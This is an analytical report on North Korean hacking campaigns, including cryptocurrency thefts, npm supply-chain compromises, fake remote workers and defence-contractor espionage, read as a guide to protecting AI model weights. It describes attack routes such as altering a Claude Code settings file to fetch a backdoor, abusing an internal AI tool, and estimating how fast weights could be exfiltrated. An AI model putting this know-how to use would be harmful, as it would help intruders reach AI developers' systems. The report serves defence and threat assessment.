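More kinds of evidence support the Bybit attribution than the Binance one. Mandiant linked the break-in at Safe to TraderTraitor after examining how the hackers worked on the developer's computer and in the Amazon account. Tracing firms separately linked the stolen money to earlier North Korean thefts. Most of the public evidence about who robbed Binance comes from tracing the money, although the FBI may have more that it hasn't published.

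### What an AI developer can learn from the thefts

In June, Binance caught the infection, replaced the computer and cancelled the credentials, which would satisfy most security checklists. Three months later, according to Binance, the hackers approached another employee and used him to reach Engineer A again. An AI developer that catches an intruder on one laptop should therefore treat the names and roles on that laptop as stolen too. Only a limited number of people can administer the servers that hold a model's weights, and replacing those people is harder than replacing passwords.

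By using the internal AI tool, the hackers avoided much of the work of lateral movement and the risk of setting off an alarm. A tool that many employees use, and that can read files or run commands for them, is already connected to their computers, and its activity looks legitimate because the company installed it. AI developers presumably use such tools at least as heavily as a cryptocurrency exchange does, and their staff may be quicker to grant new ones broad permissions.

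The deployment token is another close parallel. AI developers also run software in containers, and the programs that serve a model to customers have to load its weights. An attacker who can add software to those servers may not need to break into where the company stores the weights, just as the thieves at Binance did not need its keys. Whether this works depends on what a new container is allowed to read and whether a second person has to approve it.

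The comparison with AI developers holds only up to this point. Binance's signing service is designed to send money out of the company, so the hackers only had to make it send money to them. An AI developer's servers send out text and images, so an attacker who controls them gets answers from the model but must take further steps to copy the weights.

Copying weights also requires moving far more data than stealing cryptocurrency. To set up their authorizations on Ethereum, the hackers had Binance's service sign 50 transactions. At a generous estimate of 1,000 bytes each, these total at most about 50 kilobytes, and a terabyte of weights is 20 million times as large. A limit on outgoing data could therefore badly obstruct a theft of weights, but it would have made no difference at Binance or Bybit.

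However, the hackers' patience could make up for some of this. They controlled the two wallet engineers' computers for nine days before the theft, apparently without Binance noticing. Copying a terabyte in nine days requires a steady rate of just over 10 million bits per second, about as much as two high-definition video streams. Many offices would not notice that much traffic from a laptop, but a developer that closely watches the servers holding its weights might notice it.

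A developer would also be less able to limit the damage afterwards. Binance's partners froze almost half the money, but nobody can freeze a stolen copy of the weights, and the thief would not need to launder it.

### How far to trust a victim's account

Binance's explanation changed substantially in five days. Its *Security Incident Update*, published on October 30, suggested that the hackers had compromised one engineer's laptop to reach a service container. The next day Richard Teng, the company's co-chief executive, said that the attack was complex and that investigators had found "additional points of breach". The report of November 3 described three engineers, an internal AI tool and a campaign going back to June. Someone who relied on the first version would have concluded that compromising one laptop was enough to gain access to $6 billion.

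The later version may also be incomplete. Teng said publicly that the hackers' tools had destroyed themselves and their traces as they went, which made the attack harder to reconstruct. Binance is also keeping some technical details confidential so that other attackers can't use them. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance plans to invite independent experts to review its findings, but had announced no timetable when it published them.

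The June infection is the part of the account that most needs checking. It came from a malicious search advertisement, and the people behind it could not have known that a Binance wallet engineer would click on it. They may have caught the engineer by chance, and they may even have been other criminals. The hackers could also have found the wallet team through public profiles. If so, they spent about two months on Binance rather than five, and the case is weaker evidence of their persistence after being caught.

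Victims also have an interest in making their attackers look formidable, because a breach is easier to excuse if the attack was brilliant. Binance called the malware on Engineer B's computer "zero-day malware", which appears to mean only that his security software didn't recognize it. Engineers A and B both installed the malware themselves, so the hackers needed no zero-day in the usual sense to get in. They may have needed one to abuse the AI tool. The other known steps required good preparation and several months of work, which is within RAND's description of an OC3 operation, although nobody outside the operation knows how many people took part.

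The same problem arose after the Bybit theft. Investigators hired by Bybit found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, while Safe stressed that its wallet's smart contracts were sound. Both statements seem to be true, but each was the most flattering one available to the company concerned. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, complained that Safe's first account used vague language to brush over the issues.

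Outsiders could check the central claim about the Bybit theft. Copies of the altered script survived in the approvers' browsers and in a public web archive, and the transaction it produced is on the blockchain. The public can also verify the transfers in the Binance theft, but Binance is the only source for almost everything that happened before 20:05 on October 29.

Erased traces and withheld details could equally hide skill the hackers had. The two reports are therefore better evidence of what was enough to rob these companies than of the most TraderTraitor can do. They also mostly cover attacks that succeeded. Binance devoted most of its report to the one that got through and only a short passage to the 57 it stopped, although an AI developer would learn more from those 57 about which defences work against North Korea.

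## Attacks through developers' software, from 3CX to OpenAI's build system

Companies write only a small part of the software they run. A programmer who needs to handle dates or fetch a web page normally uses a package, which is ready-made code that somebody else maintains, and that package may depend on dozens of others. A program called a package manager downloads them all from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript. Some packages run a short script during installation. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore run code on every machine that installs it.

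This kind of supply-chain compromise saves an attacker most of the work of initial access. For the Ronin and Binance thefts, the hackers had to deceive particular engineers with fake job interviews. A tampered package arrives through a channel the victim already trusts, and nobody at the victim company has to make a mistake. But the more machines install the tampered version, the sooner somebody notices, and the victims then remove it and change their passwords. The attacker has to find the valuable victims before that happens.

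### 3CX and JumpCloud

3CX makes telephone software for businesses and claimed 600,000 customer companies in 2023. In March of that year, security firms found malware in its desktop program, which customers had downloaded from 3CX itself and which carried the company's valid signature. Mandiant investigated for 3CX and traced the break-in to X_TRADER, a futures-trading program that a 3CX employee had installed on a personal computer in 2022. Trading Technologies, which made X_TRADER, had retired it in 2020 but still offered it on its website, and the copy there contained malware.

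The hackers used the malware to steal the employee's 3CX login, and two days later they used that login to enter the company's network. They collected more credentials until they reached the build systems for the Windows and Mac versions of the phone program. A build system turns programmers' source code into the finished program that customers install. Because the hackers made their changes there, 3CX signed the malware and sent it out as an ordinary update. Mandiant said it had never seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

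3CX was probably not the original target. People installed X_TRADER to trade futures, and the security firm Symantec also found the tampered version at two energy organizations. The hackers seem to have looked through the infected computers, seen that one belonged to a 3CX employee, and realized how many businesses ran the company's software. Hackers could notice an AI developer's employee the same way. The 3CX attackers were much more selective with the company's customers. Kaspersky, another security firm, found their more capable second-stage malware on fewer than ten machines, and they seemed most interested in cryptocurrency companies.

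JumpCloud sells software that businesses use to manage their employees' accounts and computers. The software can run commands on customers' machines by design, so the hackers only had to get control of it. They began with deceptive messages on June 22, 2023, and JumpCloud noticed unusual activity on June 27. That day the hackers used JumpCloud's system to run a malicious script at a customer, but JumpCloud found no evidence of harm to customers until July 5. It eventually counted fewer than five affected customers among the more than 200,000 organizations that used its software.

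Mandiant attributed the JumpCloud attack to UNC4899, the group that later robbed Bybit. At one point the hackers connected directly from an internet address in Pyongyang, apparently because they failed to hide it. They had a huge number of organizations to choose from but seem to have wanted only a few with links to cryptocurrency. The small number of victims at 3CX and JumpCloud therefore reflects the hackers' choice of targets more than the number of organizations they could have attacked.

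### How the hackers took over Axios

Axios (unrelated to the news outlet) is a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web. Developers download it over 100 million times a week, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026).

In mid-March 2026 someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Jason Saayman, the package's lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account of what followed. The hackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service, with channels that shared the company's LinkedIn posts and profiles of supposed staff and of other open-source maintainers. They then held a video meeting on Microsoft Teams, apparently with several people present. During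 the meeting Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the hackers control of the machine.

Saayman later recognized the method from a Google Cloud report on UNC1069, which described an intrusion through a hijacked Telegram account, a fake Zoom meeting and, reportedly, an AI-generated video. The trick can also work on careful people. In *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, the programmer Willison (2026) points out that people often have to install meeting software at the last moment, and says he always clicks "yes" as fast as he can to avoid being late.

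The hackers used Saayman's npm account to publish two tampered versions of Axios on March 31, the first at 00:21 UTC and the second at about 01:00. Both versions depended on a package from the hackers that ran a script as soon as it was installed. The script checked whether the machine ran Windows, macOS or Linux and downloaded a matching backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. It then tried to delete itself and hide its traces. The backdoor contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions.

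Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes. Users reported the problem on the project's page, but the hackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another member of the project pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first had appeared. People usually download Axios about 1.7 million times in a period that long. Probably far fewer machines were infected, because many projects are set to use a specific version.

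Larsen and colleagues attributed the attack to UNC1069. The backdoor was a new version of one that the group had used before, and the server behind it had received connections from a VPN machine that the group had also used. (A VPN hides where a connection really comes from.)

### What the attack reached at OpenAI

During those three hours, an automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the tampered Axios. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the process had access to a signing certificate and to notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The certificate marks a program as OpenAI's. Notarization is Apple's check of a program before Macs will open it without a warning. Hackers with this access could have made fake OpenAI applications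 that devices accepted as real, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) by the news outlet Axios.

OpenAI concluded that the certificate was "likely not successfully exfiltrated", based on when the malware ran and when the process loaded the certificate. It treated the certificate as stolen anyway, issued a new one, hired an outside forensics firm, and worked with Apple so that nobody could notarize new software with the old one. Mac users had until May 8 to update. OpenAI also checked every notarization made with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected.

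OpenAI traced its exposure to a misconfigured build process. The process referred to one of its components by a "floating tag", a label that can be moved to newer code, instead of a commit hash, which always identifies the same code. It also set no minimum age for new packages. The tampered Axios was online for less than three hours, so a minimum age of one day would have blocked it.

The hackers tampered with a widely used package rather than singling out OpenAI, whose process fetched it automatically. Datadog (2026), which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reported that the attack also affected several components it maintains. Nobody has reported that model weights were at risk. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. OpenAI did not mention weights in its statement, and a process that signs desktop applications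 has no obvious need to access them.

These are OpenAI's own findings, and it did not describe the sequence of steps in enough detail for outsiders to check its conclusion about the certificate. If the hackers had stolen the certificate, it would have helped them disguise malware as OpenAI's software in a second attack, much as they had used 3CX's signature. But it would not have given them control of OpenAI's downloads or updates, so they would still have had to persuade people to install the fake program.

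OpenAI soon had to replace a certificate again after an attack on TanStack, another collection of JavaScript packages. The company wrote in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had sped up new protections after the Axios incident, including a minimum age for packages. This second attack shouldn't be counted as North Korean without an attribution, but it suggests that even a rich company that has just been warned needs time to close this kind of gap everywhere.

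### Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents

On June 17, 2026, North Korean hackers published 141 tampered Mastra packages within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*. Mastra is an open-source toolkit made specifically for developers building AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks.

The method closely resembled the one used on Axios. Microsoft (2026), which detected the attack, found that the hackers had taken over a maintainer's npm account and made Mastra's packages depend on one of their own, which imitated a popular package for handling dates. They had published a harmless version of it the day before and added the malware about 20 minutes before tampering with Mastra. In both attacks, the first tampered release came roughly 18 hours after the first version of the hackers' own package, which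 suggests that they were following a routine.

Early reports, including Snyk's *A forgotten contributor account compromised the entire Mastra npm package scope* (2026), described the account's owner as a former contributor whose access nobody had removed. Mastra later said that the owner was a current employee, according to the security company Penligent. The hackers had messaged the employee from a LinkedIn account they already controlled, and the employee clicked a suspicious link during the call that followed. The difference matters to other companies because they can find and close old accounts in an afternoon, but it is much harder to make sure that no current employee falls for a convincing call. Mastra had required multifactor login for its maintainers, but the hackers still managed to publish.

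Microsoft noticed the attack because someone had published the new version of Mastra's main package by hand, using an anonymous email address. An automated system had published all earlier versions.

The malware searched browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, copied browsing history and listed the programs on the machine. The hackers then took manual control of high-value targets and installed a second backdoor. Microsoft's list of what the malware collected automatically includes nothing related to AI models, so the hackers seem to have used a toolkit for AI developers mainly to reach people's wallets. But they could have looked for anything on the machines they controlled manually, and Microsoft advised victims to replace every password and access token on infected machines.

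Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a group that overlaps with UNC1069. The published details support a link to the Axios attack. In both attacks, the malware identified itself to the hackers' server as Internet Explorer 8, a browser from 2009, and used the same file name to restart itself on Windows. Google had published both details in March, so another attacker could have copied them. But Microsoft also recognized a backdoor and servers from the group's earlier campaigns.

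### The altered Claude Code settings

The hackers have also used an AI tool to spread within companies they had already broken into. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, described intrusions by UNC1069, now called MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, at cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe. The hackers posed as recruiters, sent people to fake video-call pages, and told them there to run a script to fix a fault. AI models probably wrote some of the code used in this scheme, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026).

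From there the hackers got into the organizations' internal code repositories, where programmers store source code. They changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that the assistant downloaded a backdoor the next time someone started it in that repository. They also named their access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, presumably so that an administrator would think the tokens belonged to a legitimate tool.

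*Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that none of this required a flaw in Claude Code. Its settings file can include commands that run when a session starts, and programmers are supposed to share the file so that a whole team has the same setup. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore run a command on colleagues' computers. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google called this an evolution in North Korea's use of generative AI. That seems slightly overstated, since the hackers needed only a file that runs commands and that few people check, not the model's abilities. Programming assistants have made such files common, and AI developers probably have more of them than most companies. Cornelißen recommends that a second person review changes to these files, as many teams already do for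 code.

A month earlier, on October 29, someone else attacked Claude Code's users from outside, through a tampered version of its extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. At most 5,000 people installed it in about 11 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The extension tried to open a backdoor into their computers and sent the attacker the names, but not the contents, of stored passwords and cloud access keys. Cursor traced the attack to a stolen access key for Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, according to Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026). Neither account names the attacker, so the case is not evidence about North Korea. It is still a useful comparison because the malware looked for the kind of credential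 that a thief of model weights would want.

### From a developer's machine to the weights

North Korea's hackers can get code running inside a leading AI company. It took about two weeks of impersonation and no reported zero-day. Such attacks don't require a state's resources. In the same month, a group called TeamPCP, which Larsen and colleagues link to extortion, tampered with several other widely used developer tools, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. Datadog judged that campaign unrelated to the North Korean one. The Axios and Mastra attacks both fit RAND's description of an OC3 operation, so a developer at SL3 should in principle withstand them.

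The targets so far have mostly been people and companies with cryptocurrency. Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet also seeks technology and intellectual property, but only related to cryptocurrency trading and blockchains. If the government gave such a group a different goal, much of the method could stay the same. The malware already reports a machine's name, its user and the programs on it, which may be enough to recognize an AI developer. The hackers' use of 3CX suggests that they can spot and exploit an unplanned opportunity.

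The hackers' code ran at OpenAI and nothing seems to have come of it, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if they were looking for AI companies from the start. They had less than three hours and probably a great many infected machines to sort through, and the machines that run automated jobs like OpenAI's often exist for only a few minutes.

The separation between those machines and the weights is more reassuring. Axios and Mastra are written for JavaScript and TypeScript, which companies use mostly for websites and applications. Developers train and run large models mainly with Python software, which comes from a different registry. TeamPCP tampered with packages in that registry too, and this route would bring attackers closer to the weights. The backdoor would still need to contact its operators. The script in the tampered Axios first had to download the backdoor from the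 hackers' server, so it would have achieved little on a machine that could not connect to unfamiliar addresses. A developer that blocks such connections from the servers holding its weights has a defence that works even if it installs a tampered package.

Waiting until packages reach a minimum age before installing them is cheaper, but it works only if somebody notices the tampering before then. It would have stopped the malicious versions of Axios, which outsiders detected within an hour. It would have done much less against the tampered 3CX program, which customers were installing for weeks, or the altered script at Safe, which behaved normally for almost everyone except Bybit. Hackers who wanted one company's model weights would have good reason to prefer a quiet attack through a supplier. North Korean hackers have carried out both quiet attacks and ones that were quickly detected.

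## Court records on North Koreans hired under false names

Getting a job at a particular company is a more direct way into it than tampering with a popular package, because hackers cannot choose which companies install the package. Thousands of North Koreans have taken remote programming jobs abroad under false names. The hackers who robbed Ronin and Binance instead posed as employers. US prosecutors have described the hiring scheme in indictments and guilty pleas, which draw on bank records, text messages and laptops seized in searches.

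### How the scheme works

The fullest account is an indictment that the Justice Department (2025) brought in Massachusetts against a group active from about 2021 to October 2024. The group used real Americans' identities. It looked up more than 700 people through an account that one member had opened with an online background-check service, then made driver's licenses and Social Security cards that combined a real person's details with a worker's photograph. A background check on such an applicant can easily come back clean because it covers the real person's history, not the worker's. Some Americans also lend their names. The Justice Department accused a Maryland man, Minh Phuong Vong, of letting overseas workers pose as him.

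Once hired, the worker gave the company the home address of a paid helper in the United States, and the company sent a laptop there. A home that holds many such laptops is called a laptop farm. The helper installed remote-control software or attached a device that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. The worker could then use the laptop from abroad, often from the Chinese cities of Dandong and Shenyang near the North Korean border, while appearing to the employer to be in New Jersey. One helper was an active-duty member of the US military with a Secret clearance.

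Employers paid the wages into accounts that the helpers or their partners controlled. One front company received about $465,000 from US employers and sent about $376,000 of it to accounts linked to partners overseas.

AI has made the scheme easier to run. CrowdStrike found that workers use chatbots to write their messages and to hold several jobs at once (Gerut, 2025, *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*). CrowdStrike also thinks they very likely use AI to change how their faces look in live video interviews, which would let one person apply for the same job several times.

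### What the courts have established

| Case | Extent | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | 309 jobs | $17.1 million in wages | Pleaded guilty; 8.5 years in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | More than 100 companies | More than $5 million in revenue; at least $3 million in costs to employers | Pleaded guilty; 9 years, and 7 years 8 months |
| Kim Kwang Jin and three others, charged in Georgia | Two companies | More than $900,000 in stolen cryptocurrency | Charged in June 2025 |
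| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena Carrillo and 12 others, charged in Ohio | More than 70 companies | About $3 million in wages | Charged in October 2026 |

Helpers can be cheap to hire. Chapman kept 90 laptops and charged the North Koreans $176,850, about 1 percent of what the workers earned, according to Fortune (2025). The Wangs and four other helpers received nearly $700,000 in total, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

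The United Nations estimates that the whole scheme earns $250 million to $600 million a year. The wages in the table total about $25 million over several years, a tenth of the UN's lowest figure for a single year. Either prosecutors have found a small part of the scheme or the UN's estimate is too high, and the court records don't show which.

Prosecutions have made the scheme harder to run but have not stopped it. In September 2026, federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, which has helped the investigators, expected only a limited effect. According to an updated FBI advisory described in the article, the workers now look for Americans who are short of money and pay them to stand in at interviews and drug tests. Some hire freelancers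 in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do the work.

### The theft from a defence contractor

One victim in the Massachusetts case was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors call it Company C. It hired software engineers under three of the group's false identities within six weeks.

The first two applied to Company C on December 7, 2023. One used the stolen identity of "Lan Duc N." Until two weeks earlier, someone had been using that identity to work for a Massachusetts semiconductor distributor. The other called himself "William D.", and a third, "Christopher M.", applied in January. Company C sent their laptops to New Jersey, New York and California, so checking for employees who shared an address would have found nothing.

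On January 19, 2024, Zhenxing Wang installed two remote-control programs on the first laptop. Between then and April 2, someone overseas used the laptop to download technical files from Company C's servers. Some of the files were marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology. The company fired "Christopher M." on April 3 and seems to have stopped paying all three at about the same time. It had paid them about $77,000 in total and lost about $106,000 more on legal fees, network repairs and other costs.

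In an earlier announcement of the charges, the Justice Department said that the group's victims included a "cleared defense contractor", a company authorized to handle classified information. This is probably Company C, but ITAR files are not necessarily classified.

The case is good evidence that North Koreans can get hired at a sensitive company and copy technical data for up to ten weeks, but much weaker evidence that they could get past strong internal barriers. Company C had given the worker a laptop and a network account, and prosecutors describe no further protection that he had to defeat. They also give no figure for how much he took, and it is unclear whether anyone had ordered the theft or he simply copied what he could reach.

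No court has tested the account of how the files were stolen. The Wangs pleaded guilty to conspiracies involving fraud and money laundering, and in Kejia Wang's case identity theft, but not to stealing the files. Prosecutors have not named the person who stole them, and the other eight defendants were still at large when the Wangs were sentenced in April 2026.

The Georgia case involves money rather than technical data, but the alleged scheme took more patience. According to the Justice Department, an Atlanta blockchain company hired Kim Kwang Jin in about December 2020, and a Serbian company hired his colleague Jong Pong Ju in May 2021. Both did their jobs until their employers trusted them with access to cryptocurrency. Jong took about $175,000 in February 2022. A month later, about 15 months after he started, Kim altered the code of two of his employer's programs and took about $740,000.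 The Serbian company had also hired a third North Korean on Jong's recommendation. Referrals could be just as useful at an AI developer, because a colleague's word may count for more than a background check. The Justice Department's claims are allegations, and the four men charged have not stood trial.

### What CrowdStrike's 47 percent counts

According to CrowdStrike (2026), the North Korean workers, whom it calls Famous Chollima, accounted for 47 percent of state-backed "hands-on-keyboard" operations against technology companies in the year to March 2026. In these operations a person controls the victim's computer directly instead of leaving malware to run by itself. A North Korean who logs in to his work laptop from Shenyang fits that description. In its press release, CrowdStrike links the figure to remote jobs that the group won with AI-enhanced personas and American front companies,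 so much of the 47 percent may be hired workers doing their assigned work.

The title of Collins's *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (2026) is misleading, because the North Korean group Famous Chollima accounts for 47 percent of state-backed operations, not of all attacks. CrowdStrike attributes 65 percent of all hands-on operations against the tech sector to criminals, which leaves at most 35 percent for states and at most about 16 percent for Famous Chollima.

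CrowdStrike also says that groups linked to China carried out more than 58 percent of state-backed "targeted intrusions" against the same sector. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they must be shares of different totals. An AI developer worried about its research should probably pay more attention to the Chinese groups, since CrowdStrike thinks they want technology, while Famous Chollima mainly wants money.

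Other counts measure earlier stages. Recorded Future, another security company, saw one cluster of these workers apply to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). An application takes almost no effort and gives the applicant no access, so this number mostly reflects how hard the group was trying. CrowdStrike's count of more than 320 companies infiltrated in a year, which Gerut reports, is more serious because those companies had hired someone, though a hired worker starts with only the access his employer gives him. Neither count measures how many companies lost data.

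### What AI developers have disclosed

Anthropic wrote in its November 2026 securities filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Such filings routinely list hypothetical risks, but this one had already occurred. Anthropic named no country in that statement, which covers applicants rather than people it hired. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Checks during hiring would not detect pressure that begins later.

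Both Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring people to look for insiders. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports a rise from nine to 22 at OpenAI, using hiring data from Revelio Labs. OpenAI now wants its senior investigators to have a US security clearance and at least eight years' experience, while in early 2024 it asked for three years' experience for a similar but more junior job.

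Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk. OpenAI has put turnstiles and separate zones in its offices. Turnstiles don't protect against remote employees, but the companies are also worried about other spies. Huxiu reports that in October someone found a recording device behind a television in a meeting room used by OpenAI's executives.

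These measures are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell how well they work. The hiring figures could mean that the companies caught many false applicants, or that they discovered how easily a false applicant could get through.

### From a remote job to the weights

Most of these workers seem to be after wages. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that in October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the leader of a group of workers in Russia, whose job included making sure the workers met their earnings targets. A defector cited by Gerut put the target at $10,000 a month. A worker under that pressure has good reason not to steal data, because doing so could draw attention and put his job at risk.

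That restraint disappears when the job ends. The FBI's updated advisory describes workers who, after losing their jobs, used stolen data to threaten their former managers and demand money. They must have copied the data while they still had access. A worker at an AI developer might do the same without orders from Pyongyang, although he would probably take source code or internal documents, which are much easier to reach than model weights.

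The government might also decide that a worker's access is worth more than his salary. The Binance theft brought in more than the scheme would earn in ten years at the top of the UN's range. Gerut reports that FBI investigators have found evidence that some workers shared information with North Korea's hackers. Sharing access would also be easy, because the worker already controls the laptop remotely. A more skilled colleague could use the same connection, and the company would see the same employee on the same machine.

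The colleague would then have initial access without having sent a deceptive message or installed any malware, and would have months to learn who runs which systems. But these workers typically get jobs building websites and applications, which give them no reason to access a frontier model. At a developer that meets SL3, even researchers cannot easily copy the weights. To steal them, the hackers would still have to move laterally through the network and exfiltrate the weights, and the scheme offers little evidence that they could do either against a well-defended company.

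Anything saved on a laptop at the helper's home has already left the company's premises, as Company C's files had. A developer that limits how much data leaves its network should therefore also apply the limit to its employees' laptops.

Requiring people in the jobs closest to the model weights to work in an office would block much of the scheme. A paid stand-in can pass an interview and a drug test, but he would struggle to do a researcher's work in front of colleagues every day. The developer's suppliers may be easier to infiltrate. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the victims in the Ohio case included cybersecurity companies. The applicants Recorded Future followed often tried staffing and consulting firms. A worker at one of these companies could gain access to an AI developer that would not have hired him directly.

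Court records cover only people whom investigators caught, and dozens of laptops in one house are relatively easy to find. One careful person sent to a single AI developer, with one laptop and no other jobs, would leave far fewer traces. The lack of a known case at an AI developer is therefore only mildly reassuring. But the Massachusetts group got into more than 100 companies, and prosecutors described a theft of technical files in detail at only one. Either such thefts were rare even among workers who had the chance, or most of the companies never found out what had been copied.

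## Thefts of technical secrets by North Korea, Vietnam and other regional states

Company C, the California contractor that hired North Koreans who used false names, had given the thief a laptop and a network account. Hackers who steal technical files from outside have to get in, find the files and copy them out. Most thieves of model weights would have to do the same, so these cases resemble weight theft more closely than the cryptocurrency thefts do.

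### Andariel's thefts from contractors and air bases

In July 2024 a grand jury in Kansas indicted Rim Jong Hyok, who worked for North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he and other members of Andariel extorted money from American hospitals by encrypting their files, then used some of it to rent servers. They used the servers to break into NASA, two US Air Force bases, and American, South Korean and Taiwanese defence contractors. They also stole research data from an energy company in Shenzhen, although China is North Korea's most important ally.

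The hackers typically got in through publicly known flaws that the victims had not fixed. The best known was Log4Shell, a flaw in a component that many programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021, and both air bases were still vulnerable in April 2022. The NASA break-in also involved Log4Shell, according to *NASA Cybercrime Sleuths Aid Nation-Wide Investigation to Expose North Korean Ransomware Scheme*, an account by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

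| Victim | Way in | Time inside | Data taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Log4Shell | More than three months | Over 17 gigabytes |
| Randolph Air Force Base | Log4Shell | Over two weeks | Nearly 1 gigabyte |
| Robins Air Force Base | Log4Shell | Over ten days | Over 1 gigabyte |
| Oregon contractor | Same malware script as at NASA | Over a month | Over 3 terabytes, compressed |
| Michigan maker of military equipment | Same malware script as at NASA | Seven months | Not stated |
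| California satellite maker | Not stated | More than a month | Not stated |
| Massachusetts contractor | Not stated | Several months | Over 30 gigabytes |
| One Taiwanese and two South Korean contractors | Not stated | Not stated | Part of a 250-gigabyte collection |

The Oregon theft is the most relevant to model weights because the hackers removed more data than the one or two terabytes that a trillion-parameter model takes up. If the theft took a month, they transferred an average of about 9 million bits per second. The volume stolen is better documented than in the Sony attack.

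However, prosecutors don't say whether anyone at the Oregon company was monitoring how much data left its network. The theft shows that Andariel has the servers and the patience to move terabytes, but it's unclear whether the group could do so against a developer that limits outgoing data.

The NASA investigation suggests that a cap on the volume of outgoing data would help, because it works whether or not the files are encrypted. The hackers packed the stolen data into an encrypted file, and investigators could see the contents only after going through thousands of records of the hackers' commands and finding the password. Software that inspects outgoing files for secrets would probably have missed it.

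Much of what the hackers took seems to have had modest value. The three terabytes from Oregon included "limited technical information" on maritime and uranium-processing projects. Many of the technical files from Massachusetts dated from 2010 or earlier. At NASA, the hackers got into a portal belonging to the Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud. The material from South Korea and Taiwan looks more useful, since it included design information on tanks, fighter jets, rockets and torpedoes.

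The operations were also cheap. Andariel demanded two bitcoin from the Kansas hospital, worth roughly $100,000 at the time, and prosecutors link most of the break-ins to four rented servers. Operations on that scale fit well within the budget RAND assigns to an OC3 operation, and some of the break-ins may have been OC2. Rim is still at large, so the allegations haven't been tested in court.

### How Andariel searches a network

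A day after the indictment, American, British and South Korean agencies published a joint advisory on the group's methods. According to FBI and CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), the hackers research new entries in the US government's public database of software flaws as they appear, then scan the internet for servers that still have those flaws. They have attacked many organizations at once. The advisory lists more than 40 flaws that they had researched.

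Once inside a network, they collect passwords and move to other machines. One of their tools lists every file on a drive with its size and last-opened date. Some of their malware has searched for military terms in English and Korean. They pack the files they want into archives and often upload them to an ordinary cloud storage account, sometimes by logging in to it directly from the victim's network.

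The same tool would find model weights easily, because few other files are as large. A developer can't rely on obscurity once an attacker controls a machine that can read the weights. The uploads to cloud storage are also a concern, because AI developers move large amounts of data to and from cloud services every day. A developer could allow transfers only to its own accounts, but this would be harder on a laptop than on the servers that hold the weights.

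The agencies reported that the hackers often mistyped commands, which suggested that they were improvising rather than copying from a manual, and that several of their programs were labeled as coming from "Microsoft Cooperation" instead of Microsoft Corporation. The FBI and CISA add that the hackers have sometimes had great success using only free, publicly available malware. This is better evidence of the victims' weak defenses than of the hackers' limits, because a group has no reason to use its best tools where free ones work.

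### South Korea's nuclear research institute

On May 14, 2021, hackers entered the internal network of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), which studies reactors and nuclear fuel. They got in through a flaw in the VPN server that staff use to connect remotely, according to The Record (2021). The flaw was exploited from thirteen internet addresses, one of which was linked to servers used by Kimsuky.

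The institute discovered the break-in on May 31 and at first tried to cover it up, according to CPO Magazine. It later apologized and blamed "working-level staff".

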